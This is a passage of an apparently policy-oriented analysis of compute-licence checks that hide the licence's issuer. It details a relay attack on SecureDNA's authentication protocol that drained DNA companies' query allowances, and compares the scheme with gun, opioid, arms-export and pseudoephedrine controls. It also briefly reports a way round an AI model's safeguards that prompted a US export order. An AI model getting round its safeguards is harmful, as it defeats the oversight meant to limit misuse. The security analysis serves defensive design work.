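The written descriptions of SecureDNA were too vague to analyse, so Sherman and colleagues reconstructed the protocols from version 1.0.8 of the source code, about 64,000 lines, and from network traffic on their own copy of the system. They wrote formal models of three protocols: the one in which a DNA company and a server identify themselves to each other, the basic order, and the exemption. They ran the models through a program that searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run when an attacker controls the network but can't break the cryptography. The review didn't cover the biology, the underlying mathematics or the private software that SecureDNA uses to monitor for abuse.

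The main flaw was in the first protocol, SCEP. It was meant to authenticate both sides, but only the DNA company could be sure whom it was talking to. A corrupt keyserver could exploit this as follows:

1. The company connects to the corrupt keyserver and sends its certificate and a random number.
2. The corrupt keyserver connects to an honest server and presents both as its own.
3. The honest server replies with another random number, which the corrupt keyserver passes to the company.
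4. The company signs a message containing both numbers and its own certificate. Nothing in the message says which server it is for.
5. The corrupt keyserver forwards the signature, and the honest server accepts it as the company.

The attacker could then use up the company's daily allowance of database queries, and do the same with other companies. The allowance exists to stop people from working out what is in the database by trying one sequence after another. Besides known hazards, the database includes some mutated versions of them, and someone who knew which mutants it contained could order one that it didn't.

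Sherman and colleagues built a working version of the attack but rate the risk as low. An attacker would first have to take over a keyserver or trick companies into connecting to a fake one, and SecureDNA's monitoring would eventually detect the extra queries. The attack alone also doesn't give anyone a dangerous sequence.

The allowance was also weak for a simpler reason. Each company wrote its own daily limit into its certificate and could choose any number up to 64 bits long. The servers counted queries by the certificate's identifier, but a company could make as many certificates as it liked, each with a new identifier.

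The exemption system inherited SCEP's flaw. In a longer version of the paper, Sherman and colleagues show that the order stays secret, but that the database server can't verify that a permit and passcode came from a genuine DNA company. The passcode isn't tied to a particular order, so a dishonest server that receives it could use it for another one. The database server also gets the permit and passcode together, which removes much of the benefit of a second factor.

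The database's answers weren't tied to the orders either. If a company had reconnected using the same encryption keys, an attacker on the network could have replaced the answer to one order with the answer to another, and the company might have made a hazardous sequence or refused a lawful customer. SecureDNA's software doesn't allow such reconnections, so only future versions could have been vulnerable to this attack.

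### How the developers responded

Sherman and colleagues met the SecureDNA team in June and July 2025. Version 1.1.0 adopted their repair, which adds both sides' certificates and a session identifier to the messages each side signs. The repair took about five lines of code. The new version also has an optional mode in which the database server signs its answer together with a hash of the query, which could prevent answers from being swapped.

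The team disagreed about how much the rest mattered. It said keeping the database secret is not very important because most of the hazards, apart from a few new ones, are already in public documents. It also relies mainly on monitoring to catch abuse, and revokes certificates when it finds any. Sherman and colleagues reply that monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years, and that a better protocol would prevent some of the abuse. That seems right, especially since the repair is five lines long. In the slides for their talk, they also complain that SecureDNA was "slow to engage" (Sherman and colleagues).

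SecureDNA designed its own certificates instead of using X.509, because the team found X.509 complex, poorly supported in its programming language and unable to split a root key among several holders. Sherman and colleagues see no compelling reason for a custom design, since X.509 already lets designers add their own fields. A compute-licensing body that wanted several governments to share its root key would also have to choose between X.509 and its own certificate format.

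### What carries over to compute

SecureDNA's way of delegating authority would suit compute licences. The foundation decides who may issue permits, and an officer who knows the laboratory issues each one. Similarly, a common body could certify national authorities, which would then issue the licences. Permits and licences both have a limited scope, and the seller checks them before supplying anything.

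A compute licence is harder to delegate further than a DNA permit. If a university issues two narrower permits that both cover the same virus, nobody can order anything the original permit didn't allow. But if a company with a licence for 10^26 FLOP could issue sub-licences of 0.6 × 10^26 to two subsidiaries, the subsidiaries could together exceed the original ceiling while each stayed within its own limit. Somebody would have to add up the sub-licences as well as the compute.

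A check at the point of sale also works only if enough sellers make it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the American think tank IFP, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, and reports that a determined buyer can still get hazardous sequences from companies that screen badly or not at all. According to Sherman and colleagues, a buyer could also avoid the check by purchasing a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. Buying 30,000 AI chips would cost thousands of times as much, so a check on compute would be harder to avoid in this respect.

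Unlike a computing provider, a DNA company can check exactly what the buyer will get. The order describes the product completely, so the company can compare it letter by letter with the permit before making anything, and refuse to ship a sequence that isn't listed. A provider can learn almost nothing about the model from a request for 30,000 chips for 96 days. The same chips could train a weather model or one that is good at hacking, and the bill would be much the same. Even if the buyer proved it was running the approved code on the approved data, this would show only that the run matched the application. The authority would still have had to predict what the model would be able to do.

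Testers can also check a DNA screener against known answers. Since August 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, has supplied SecureDNA and two other organisations with 1,000 sequences a month. Of these, 200 should trigger an alarm, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. Nobody could write a similar answer key for training runs, because developers often find out what a model can do only after training it.

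One advantage of compute over DNA is that a provider can cut off a buyer partway through a training run, while a company can't recall DNA it has already shipped.

### When a proof covers only part of a system

SecureDNA's cryptography came with a rigorous mathematical proof, which the review doesn't dispute. The proof covered how the coded fingerprints are calculated, including what happens if some keyservers cheat. The weaknesses were in parts of the system the proof didn't cover, which included the query limits and exemptions.

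The published security proofs for issuer-hiding credentials have a similarly narrow scope. They can show that nobody can forge a credential and that a customer's proof doesn't reveal which authority signed it, but not that a provider's software connects that proof to the right customer or rental. A dishonest cloud provider could use the corrupt keyserver's trick by passing another provider's challenge on to its own buyer. The compute it rented from the other provider would then count against the buyer's licence, just as the keyserver's queries counted against the DNA company's allowance.

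The buyer's proof and signature should therefore cover the amount of compute and the rental dates, as well as the provider's name and the challenge. If a shared counter reports that a licence has 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP left, it should sign that reply together with the query and the time, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as current. The identifier under which the counter totals a buyer's use must come from the licence. If buyers could choose their own identifiers, as the DNA companies could, they could reset their totals to zero by choosing new ones.

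Sherman and colleagues recommend stating the security goals precisely and checking a formal model of the protocols during design. For a compute licence, the model should cover renewal, revocation and the counter as well as the first proof. Checking it would reveal a missing name in a signed message, but finding programming errors takes a separate review of the code. One such error in Longfellow let a prover add text after the end of a signed document.

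Monitoring would be a less useful fallback if the issuer were hidden. SecureDNA can email the biosafety officer about each use of a permit because the permit contains the officer's address, and the officer might notice an order that the laboratory never placed. A cloud provider that didn't know the issuer could notify only the buyer, which would help expose someone using a stolen licence but not a buyer misusing its own.

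## Guns, medicines and exports compared with compute

SecureDNA is only a few years old, but governments have made sellers of other dangerous goods check their buyers for decades. If those checks work, that might be a reason to expect compute licences to work too. The table compares checks on gun sales by American dealers, opioid sales to American pharmacies, international arms sales, and sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people also use to make methamphetamine.

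| Goods | Who issues the permission? | What does the seller check? | Does the seller learn the issuer? | Does anyone add up purchases from different sellers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns sold by one US dealer to another | A federal agency, the ATF | A certified copy of the buyer's licence | Yes | No |
| Opioids sold to US pharmacies | A federal agency, the DEA | The pharmacy's registration, and whether the order looks suspicious | Yes | Yes, weeks or months later |
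| Arms exports | Usually the buyer's government | An end-user certificate, which the exporter's government also examines | Yes | No shared count |
| Pseudoephedrine | Nobody licenses the buyer, but a government issues the buyer's photo ID | The ID and the amount | Yes, from the ID | Yes, immediately, in states that share a log |

### Gun dealers

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses American gun dealers. A dealer who sells a gun to a customer in another state usually ships it to a second dealer there, who hands it over. Before shipping, the first dealer must get a certified copy of the second dealer's licence.

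The first dealer can also look up the licence on a free website called FFL eZ Check. According to ATF's *Federal Firearms License Search*, the dealer enters the first three and last five digits of the licence number. If the licence is active, the site shows details such as its expiry date, which the dealer can compare with the copy. NSSF, the firearms industry's trade association, recommended the site in *ATF Offers FFL eZ Check to Protect Against ‘Fake’ Federal Firearms Licensees* (2022) because swindlers had been posing as licensed dealers.

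In May 2026, ATF tried to let dealers use the website instead of the certified copy. ATF (2026) expected no controversy because the site had been running since 2002. It received 3,695 comments and withdrew the rule on 6 July, citing adverse comments (ATF, *Licensee “eZ Check” Verification for Transfers; Withdrawing Direct Final Rule*, 2026). Dealers must therefore still get the copy, which can't show whether ATF has since revoked the licence. The website can show this, but checking it remains optional. A compute scheme should do the reverse and make the up-to-date check compulsory.

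The website closes for maintenance every weekend, from Saturday afternoon until six on Sunday morning. A gun shipment can wait until Monday, but suspending the example training run for those 14 hours would cost $840,000 in idle chips. Providers would need either a grace period or a revocation list they can download and check offline.

ATF doesn't add up the guns a dealer gets from other dealers, and dealers don't report these transfers. When ATF estimated the savings from its rule, it had to assume that half of the country's 45,605 active dealers made one affected transfer a year. The lack of a count matters less than it would for compute, because a dealer's licence doesn't limit the number of guns.

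### Arms exports

An arms exporter usually has to show its own government an end-user certificate. This document, typically from the buyer's government, states who will use the weapons and often includes a promise not to pass them on without permission. Countries differ in how they use these certificates and in how carefully officials check them.

In October 2002, a United Nations panel of experts reported that more than 200 tonnes of old Yugoslav weapons had gone from Belgrade to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo, on a forged Nigerian end-user certificate. A digital signature would have made that forgery much harder, but it would not stop a government from signing a genuine certificate and then passing the weapons on.

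Arms exporting is the only one of the four systems in which sellers routinely deal with permissions from many governments, as cloud providers would under a compute treaty. But the exporter's government needs to know which government signed, because that government is usually the customer, and selling rifles to Nigeria is a different decision from selling them to Liberia. A training-compute licence could hide its issuer only because the participating governments would have agreed in advance to honour one another's licences equally.

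Exporting countries don't keep a shared running total of what each buyer has bought, although some tell one another about sales they have refused.

### Opioids and the customer's total

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies that handle opioids. A distributor has to know its customers and report suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones.

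A pharmacy can avoid suspicion by dividing its orders among several distributors. Suppose 10,000 pills a month is normal for a pharmacy of its size, and it buys that amount from each of six distributors. Every order looks ordinary, but the pharmacy receives 60,000 pills a month. The distributors couldn't see the total from their own records, but the DEA could, because distributors and manufacturers have to report their sales to its database, ARCOS.

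The U.S. House bill *Using Data to Prevent Opioid Diversion Act of 2018*, introduced that July, called the DEA's failure to share these totals a barrier to stopping suspicious orders. It cited reports that distributors had sent nearly 21 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, between 2006 and 2016. That is about 7,000 pills for each of the town's roughly 3,000 residents.

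Missing totals may not be the whole explanation. *Combating the Opioid Epidemic* (2018), the transcript of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing that May, includes a challenge to the distributors' claim that only the DEA could see the full picture. Distributors could visit pharmacies and obtain market data. There were also so few residents that a distributor could have noticed that its own sales were far too high.

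The DEA began sharing some of the data in February 2018. Its first tool showed a distributor how many competitors had sold a drug to a prospective customer in the previous six months, but not how much they had sold (DEA, 2018). LexBlog's *DEA gives wholesalers access to some ARCOS data but not quantities purchased* (2018) called this nearly useless. In the example, the tool would show six suppliers, as it would for an honest pharmacy that split an order for 10,000 pills six ways.

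Congress fixed this in October 2018 by putting a version of the House bill into a larger law on opioids, the SUPPORT Act. The DEA now had to provide quantities as well, without identifying the sellers. DEA (2019) describes an improved tool that showed how much each unnamed distributor had sold. The current version, in training slides from DEA (2025), works as follows:

1. The distributor enters the pharmacy's registration number and selects the drugs.
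2. The tool looks up the pharmacy's purchases over a rolling six-month period.
3. It shows the number of suppliers and the quantity ordered, in grams and in doses.

A seventh distributor looking up the pharmacy in the example would see six suppliers and 360,000 pills. It could ask the pharmacy to explain the figure, or refuse the order, without learning who its rivals were. The law also introduced fines for companies that failed to consider the data, according to a speech by one of the senators behind the law (Feinstein, 2019).

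This is the closest existing precedent for counting compute privately across providers, but its privacy is limited. The DEA sees every sale, with names. The tool also hides rivals poorly when there are only a few of them. Suppose a buyer of compute used two providers, and a similar tool reports that the buyer bought 10^26 FLOP in total. A provider that sold 0.6 × 10^26 of it can subtract to find that the other sold 0.4 × 10^26. If only one other company in the region has enough spare chips to supply that much, the provider also knows which company it was.

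A compute counter could reveal less than the DEA does. A training-compute licence has a fixed ceiling, so the counter would only need to show the provider whether the proposed sale would keep the buyer within it. The buyer should have to approve each query, or a provider could keep trying different amounts until it had worked out the buyer's total. The DEA sets no fixed ceiling for each pharmacy, so distributors need the quantities to judge whether an order is suspicious.

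Reporting on the DEA's schedule would also be too slow for compute. Companies report monthly or quarterly, and each report is due on the 15th of the month after the reporting period ends. A quarterly report covering a sale on 1 January is due on 15 April, but a 96-day training run that started on 1 January would finish on 6 April. Monthly reports would be better, but a buyer using 30,000 chips at each of three providers would reach 10^26 FLOP after 32 days. By 15 February, when the January reports were due, the buyer would be about 40% over the limit.

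The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that the DEA's systems were not designed for real-time analysis. Feinstein also pointed out in 2019 that a pharmacy could transfer up to 5% of its stock of controlled medicines to another pharmacy without immediately reporting it, which would make the second pharmacy's recorded total too low. A company that resold part of its rented compute would cause the same problem.

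### The pseudoephedrine log

Federal law limits each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month. Shops must keep it behind the counter, check the customer's identity and record the sale. With paper logbooks, a customer who had reached the limit at one pharmacy could buy more at another, so many states adopted a shared electronic log called NPLEx.

The pharmacist enters the sale before completing it. The system adds the amount to the customer's earlier purchases in all participating states and alerts the pharmacist to refuse the sale if the total is over the limit. The pharmacist can override this in special circumstances, such as a threat of violence. According to a GAO study of methamphetamine laboratories, the system recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states in 2011 and blocked about 435,000 more. Some were blocked for reasons other than the limit, such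 as the buyer's age.

The log enforces the limit well against anyone who uses a single identity, but methamphetamine makers recruit other people to buy for them, a practice called smurfing. GAO describes a Tennessee ring of at least eight people who used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams in nine months. The system blocked only one of their purchases. The ring hardly needed the false IDs to stay within the limit, since eight people buying 9 grams a month under their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time.

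The log doesn't seem to have reduced the number of laboratories. Kentucky began electronic tracking in June 2008, and reports of methamphetamine laboratories and related sites there rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. These figures alone don't show how many there would have been without the log, but an audit by the Tennessee Comptroller (2013) found that trends in four states with electronic tracking were no different from those in other states that produced a lot of methamphetamine.

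Police in Indiana and Tennessee complained that the new log blocked sales over the limit, which left them no offence to investigate. Under their earlier systems, people could exceed the limit, and the record of the sale helped officers get a search warrant. A compute counter would have a similar drawback, though the authorities could make it an offence to attempt to exceed a licence and require the counter's operator to report blocked rentals.

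The log updates fast enough for compute, but it gives customers little privacy. It records names and addresses, and Equifax, which operates it, advertises that police can search for suspects and follow sales at up to five chosen shops almost as they happen. The DEA's tool hides rival sellers from one another, but it is far too slow. The single-use tokens described earlier could in principle give an immediate count with more privacy than either system offers.

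### Why none of them hides the issuer

In all four systems, the seller can tell who issued the permission, and in most of them hiding it would serve little purpose. Gun dealers already know that ATF issues the licences, and opioid distributors know that the DEA registers pharmacies. A pharmacist can see which state issued a driving licence, but that hardly matters when the log combines purchases from all participating states. For arms exports, hiding the issuer would usually also hide the customer.

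The lack of a precedent isn't evidence that issuer hiding would fail, because none of these regulators has had to make sellers honour licences from several governments equally while keeping secret which government issued each one. The DNA permits and passports discussed earlier don't involve quite that problem either.

Designers of a compute scheme can't point to a successful example of a licence that hides its issuer. The systems for guns, medicines and exports provide no evidence that sellers would accept a permission from an unnamed authority, or that courts and inspectors could deal with one when something went wrong. A cryptographic proof that a credential hides its issuer doesn't show that a cloud company's lawyers will be comfortable with it.

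### The argument from analogy

Advocates of controls on compute have borrowed from banking and aviation as well as from controls on dangerous goods. Applied to the goods above, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some goods can do serious harm in the wrong hands.
2. Governments reduce that harm by making sellers check their buyers.
3. Large amounts of compute can also do serious harm, because developers could use them to train dangerous models.
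4. Compute resembles the other goods in the respects that make sellers' checks work.
5. So governments could reduce the harm from dangerous models by making providers check for a training-compute licence.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but the second is only partly true. According to GAO, reports of methamphetamine laboratories and related sites fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, and officials attributed most of the drop to the new limits on pseudoephedrine. By 2010 the number had risen above 15,000 again, because producers had turned to a simpler way of making the drug and to smurfing, in which several people each buy no more than the legal limit. The opioid case is less encouraging, because checking that a pharmacy has the registration it needs to order opioids would not stop it from ordering too much.

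The third premise is only as strong as the link between compute and danger, which is indirect.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Compute differs from the other goods in ways that would make some checks easier and others much harder. The analogy gives reasonable support to checks on large rentals, as long as somebody adds up rentals across providers. It gives much less support to the idea that such checks could control the training of dangerous models in general.

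### What makes compute easier to check

A compute provider can cut off a rental partway through, while a dealer can't recall a gun it has shipped. If the provider finds out on day 72 of a 96-day training run that the buyer's licence was forged, it can still prevent the last quarter of the training. But the buyer may keep a copy of the partly trained model and could finish training it elsewhere. Cutting off the buyer works much better if other providers know to refuse it.

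It also helps that the buyers are few and well known. The DEA has about 1.8 million registrants, while a compute scheme would probably begin with a few dozen licence holders, and officials could visit all of them. A busy pharmacist might accept a false driving licence, but a new company trying to buy $138 million of chips would probably be asked where its money came from.

However, having few buyers makes it harder to hide who they are. Removing the names from a log would protect millions of pharmacy customers much better than a few dozen AI developers.

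### What makes compute harder to check

Compute is more like pseudoephedrine than guns because a buyer can pool it from different providers. A single gun is dangerous by itself, whereas someone making methamphetamine can buy half the pseudoephedrine needed for a batch at each of two pharmacies.

Recruiting people to buy compute would be more expensive than recruiting them to buy cold medicine. GAO found that smurfs, as the recruited medicine buyers are called, could sell a box that cost $7 or less for $30 to $100. If companies needed a licence above 10^25 FLOP, a developer could divide a run of 10^26 FLOP among just over ten front companies, but each would have to rent nearly $14 million of compute. That would rule out most amateurs, but not a government or a rich company.

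Harmless and dangerous uses are also harder to tell apart for compute than for cold medicine. People making methamphetamine buy the same pills as people with colds, but need more of them. A monthly limit of 9 grams is enough for most colds and inconvenient for a drug maker, so the pharmacist doesn't need to know what the customer plans to do. A compute threshold can similarly separate ordinary cloud customers from frontier developers, but it doesn't show which projects above the threshold are dangerous. The provider's check can therefore be no better than the authority's decision to grant the licence.

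A more serious problem is that many large developers don't rent their compute. Google and Meta, for example, train models in data centres they own, so there may be no cloud provider to check their licences. A chip supplier could check a licence when it sold the chips, but it would be selling years of computing at once. The 30,000 chips in the running example could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP every 96 days, or about 19 runs in five years, so a single check at the time of sale couldn't enforce a ceiling on each run.

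Opioid regulation offers a possible model for developers that train on their own compute. The DEA limits how much each manufacturer can make and sell in a year, according to an outline by HDA, the distributors' trade association. A government could limit a developer's own training in the same way and enforce the limit with inspections or meters on the chips. No provider would check the licence, so there would be nobody to hide the issuer from. A scheme that covered only rented compute would give developers another reason to build their own data centres.

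Finally, the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find more efficient ways to train models. The pseudoephedrine limits, which were meant to stop large producers, ran into a similar problem. Around 2007, methamphetamine makers started using the "One Pot" method, which needs little equipment beyond a two-litre plastic bottle. It makes less of the drug but needs only a few boxes of pseudoephedrine, so the limits didn't stop the people who used it. Of the laboratories seized from 2008 to 2011 whose capacity was known, more than 87% could make less than two ounces at a time.

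Suppose the compute needed to train a given dangerous model halved every year. A model that first took 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^25 after about 3.3 years. Even if chip prices stayed the same, the cost would fall from $138 million to about $14 million. A fixed threshold would then fail to cover new models as dangerous as those it once covered.

Governments could lower the threshold each year, but more companies would then need licences. That might help hide the issuer, because a provider would find it harder to guess which authority issued a licence if each had licensed hundreds of companies. But officials could no longer visit every buyer if there were thousands of smaller ones, and front companies would be cheaper to set up and easier to overlook.

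## Should the provider be kept from knowing the issuer?

The argument for hiding the issuer can be set out in four steps:

1. A provider, or the government it answers to, could use the issuer's identity to refuse certain buyers or to map other countries' AI and defence programmes.
2. The provider needs to know only that the licence is valid and covers the run.
3. Hiding the issuer costs little.
4. So a licence check should hide the issuer.

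Issuer-hiding credentials depend on the second premise. The third is true if one counts only computing time, since a few seconds of proving are negligible next to a $138 million rental. The burden that matters falls on the people who have to supervise the scheme, and the first premise needs testing before anyone takes it on.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic an export-control order covering Fable 5, which the company had released to the public three days earlier, and Mythos 5, a more powerful version. No foreign person could use either model without an export licence, even if they worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026). It couldn't separate foreigners from Americans that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

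Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

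Two weeks later Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions from the order on Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter, which named them in an annex. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to report malicious activity to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he kept the option of reimposing the controls.

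The episode supports part of the first premise by showing that a government can make a company drop its foreign customers within hours, for reasons those customers have little chance to contest. But the order concerned access to finished models, not compute, and it sorted individuals by nationality and institutions by name. It did not involve training licences, so hiding a licence's issuer would not have preserved anyone's access. According to Semafor, American officials were also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecoms company, and they had not needed a licence to find that out.

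Suppose the French government ordered its cloud companies to stop serving buyers with South Korean licences. A provider that could see the issuers would cut off only those buyers. If it couldn't see them, it would have to make every buyer prove that its licence wasn't South Korean, or stop serving anyone. Anthropic was in much the same position with nationality, and chose to comply by no longer serving anyone.

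This could count in favour of hiding the issuer, because a government might hesitate to give an order that stopped every large rental in the country. The June shutdown did annoy Americans. By the Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and the controls lasted only 18 days. However, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone, and used export controls because it knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. If that is right, the breadth of the shutdown didn't deter the government. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship. After a similar shutdown, a cloud company would probably want to know more about its buyers, including who had licensed them.

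### Other refusals, and the risk of mapping

Companies have cut off customers for political reasons before. The first three cases below come from Christakis's *When Governments Pull the Plug* (2025), and the last from Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025).

| Year | Who lost a service | What the decision depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Adobe's customers in Venezuela | Their country, under a US executive order |
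| 2022 | Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank | Its Russian parent, under US and UK sanctions |
| 2025 | Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company | The 49% stake held by Russia's Rosneft, under EU sanctions |
| 2025 | A unit of Israel's defence ministry | Evidence that it used Microsoft's cloud for surveillance |

Christakis, a law professor, stresses that such suspensions are rare. None of these decisions required a document that the customer could have withheld.

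The Israeli case is the closest to the first premise, because a cloud company refused a military customer over what the customer was doing. A French company with a licence from the defence ministry might fear the same treatment, and the issuer's name could be the only sign that its project was military. But some people will think a cloud company should be free to refuse military work. Hiding the issuer would take away that choice without the company knowing.

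Mapping is a different risk from refusal, and Christakis's cases include no example of it. But a provider that kept every licence could list which governments had approved which training runs, with dates and sizes, and its own government could demand the list. Three American companies control more than 72% of Europe's cloud market, so the US government would need to ask very few providers.

It could compile most of that list without the licences, from the buyers' names, owners and bills. The issuer's name adds information only when it is unexpected, such as when a defence ministry has approved a civilian company's project. The first premise therefore holds only for a small number of buyers.

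### DigiNotar and the weakest issuer

A provider that can't tell issuers apart has to trust the least careful one as much as the best. Web browsers have long had a similar problem, because any certificate authority on a browser's list can vouch for any website. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of such authorities at about 600 in 2011 and concluded that web connections were only as secure as the weakest one.

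That summer the weak one was DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose customers included the Dutch government. The security company that investigated gives the sequence of events in Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012):

- **17 June:** An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers.
- **1 July:** The intruder reached the part of the network with the servers that managed its certificates.
- **10 July:** The intruder issued the first false certificate.
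- **19 July:** A routine test, which had been out of order, started working again and showed that some certificates didn't match DigiNotar's records. The company revoked the false ones it knew of and thought it had contained the problem.
- **28 August:** A Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Google's Chrome browser had shown him about a false Google certificate.
- **3 September:** The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed.
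- **20 September:** A court declared the company bankrupt.

By the time of the warning, an attacker had spent weeks using the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, because the intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same machines. Browser makers had to stop trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those of its honest customers.

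The public warning came 49 days after the first false certificate. In that time, a buyer with a forged compute licence could have finished half of the 96-day training run.

Seeing the issuer helps only if somebody knows which issuer to expect. For Google's own sites, Chrome ran an extra check, known as pinning, against a record of which authorities Google used. It caught the false certificate because DigiNotar wasn't one of them. Other browsers could also read DigiNotar's name on the certificate, but they had nothing to compare it with.

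A cloud provider would often know which government to expect as the issuer of a buyer's licence. If a South Korean company with no business in Canada presented a Canadian licence, a French provider could ask why. It couldn't make this check if the issuer were hidden. The check is most reliable for buyers whose issuer the provider can guess, but hiding the issuer protects those buyers least, which weakens the case for hiding it. If a multinational could have applied in four countries, an unexpected issuer is weaker evidence of forgery, and there is more reason to hide it.

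Governments could still drop a breached authority from the accepted set, but this would reveal who had licensed its honest customers. Dropping a large authority would be harder. ENISA points out that Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market, suffered a similar attack in March 2011, and that authorities of that size may be too large to fail. If one government had licensed half the world's frontier developers, the others might keep accepting a weak key for longer than they should.

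A visible *assurance level* would let providers avoid weak issuers without learning who they are. Inspectors would grade each authority's security, and the buyer would prove that its issuer met a minimum grade. Suppose 15 of 16 authorities each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year and the sixteenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one breach is about 23%. If a provider required a grade that the sixteenth didn't have, the chance of a breach among the issuers it accepted would be 14%.

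The grade reveals little about the issuer if many authorities share it. If all 16 authorities are equally likely to be the issuer and ten meet the standard, learning that the issuer meets it reduces the provider's uncertainty from 4 bits to 3.3.

But DigiNotar would probably have earned a good grade, because an independent auditor checked it every year against the European standard for certificate authorities. According to ENISA, Fox-IT still found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection. The reliability of an assurance level depends on the inspection behind it, and a grade would not have replaced Chrome's check.

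### Telling the right regulator

Suppose on day 40 the French provider suspects its buyer of running another company's code. With an ordinary licence, it could call the South Korean authority. If it doesn't know the issuer, it could write to all five authorities, but then four foreign governments would read a possibly mistaken accusation against a South Korean company.

A common body could pass on the report without anyone else reading it. The buyer would use ElGamal, a standard encryption method, to give the provider a disguised copy of its authority's public key. In the earlier toy example, South Korea's private key is 8 and its public key is 3, and all remainders are from division by 23.

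1. The buyer picks a random number, 4. It raises the common number 2 and the public key 3 to that power, which leaves 16 and 12. It gives the provider both results, and proves in zero knowledge that they come from the key of the authority that signed its licence.
2. The provider wants to send the message 5. It picks a random number, 3, and raises the 16 and the 12 to that power, which leaves 2 and 3. It multiplies its message by the 3 to get 15.
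3. The provider sends the 2 and the 15 to the common body, which forwards them to all five authorities.
4. South Korea raises the 2 to the power of its private key. 2^8 leaves 3, and 15 ÷ 3 = 5, so it can read the message.

Canada, whose private key is 7, would get the meaningless result 10 from the same calculation. With numbers of realistic size, neither the provider nor the common body could tell which authority the message was for.

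Sending the report to the issuing authority works if that authority wants to know about the problem. If South Korea had knowingly licensed a dangerous project, the report would go to the government responsible, which could ignore it. An opener, like the party in a group signature scheme who can reveal the signer, would then have to identify the issuer. Several states could share the opener's key.

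The five governments would have to decide how many of them must agree to an inquiry. If all five must agree, South Korea can block an inquiry into its own licence. If four are enough, it needs one ally to block it. If three are enough, it needs two allies, but three states that wanted to spy on the others' programmes could also combine their shares of the key in secret, possibly without being detected. I expect most governments would prefer four, which gives reasonable protection against a single dishonest authority but not against an alliance.

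### Export law and end use

The November 2026 export rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, according to the National Law Review. Because the rule does not depend on who issued a training licence, a provider can collect all the required ownership records without knowing the issuer.

Rules about military use are more of a problem. The June order relied partly on a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence where goods or technology might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026) considers it unprecedented to apply those grounds to every foreign person, regardless of country. If the department can read the regulation that broadly, a cloud company has reason to worry. A defence ministry's signature on a licence is good evidence of a military project, and a provider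 that had arranged not to see it might have to explain why.

Sanctions raise a similar difficulty. The European Commission's guidance treats services as economic resources, which companies may not make available to anyone on the EU's sanctions list. If a sanctioned ministry had licensed a project and was also paying for it, the provider would want to know.

Governments can deal with most of this by leaving restricted bodies out of the accepted set. A valid proof would then show that the issuer wasn't one of them, which is what the provider needs to know. This works as long as the participating countries restrict the same bodies, since differences between national lists can reveal the issuer.

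### An authority that approves everything

If one of the five authorities approved every application, providers would normally notice its signature on the worst projects. If issuers were hidden, providers would see only that an accepted authority had approved each project. Developers would be drawn to the lax authority, and all five would share the blame for its approvals.

Hiding the issuer from the provider would help developers shop for the easiest regulator. Multinationals would be best able to do this, because they can choose where to apply. They are also among the few buyers whose privacy this secrecy would do much to protect.

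Each authority could publish how many licences it had issued. Suppose the five totals are 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1. A provider that knew nothing else about a buyer would have 2.0 bits of uncertainty about the issuer, compared with 2.3 if all five were equally likely. That is a small loss of privacy if the authorities publish once a year. With weekly figures, a provider might see one country's total fall from 1 to 0 in the week the buyer's licence expired.

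However, totals are a poor guide to quality, because an authority with six licences in force may have refused 30 applications or none. The authorities should also publish their refusals, and the common body should read a sample of the approved applications. Opening the licence after a serious accident would also, over time, give each authority a record that others could judge.

### Rules instead of cryptography

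A treaty could require providers to treat a licence from any accepted authority like one from their own government. Christakis proposes something similar for sanctions on digital services. His regime would be open and non-discriminatory, with shared definitions, quick coordination between authorities and basic due process. He admits that the political climate is poor for sweeping agreements.

A buyer that lost its service unfairly could then go to court. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored its service just before a hearing, though it was also in talks with the EU. After the June order, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the US government. Both companies knew why they had been cut off, which made suing easier.

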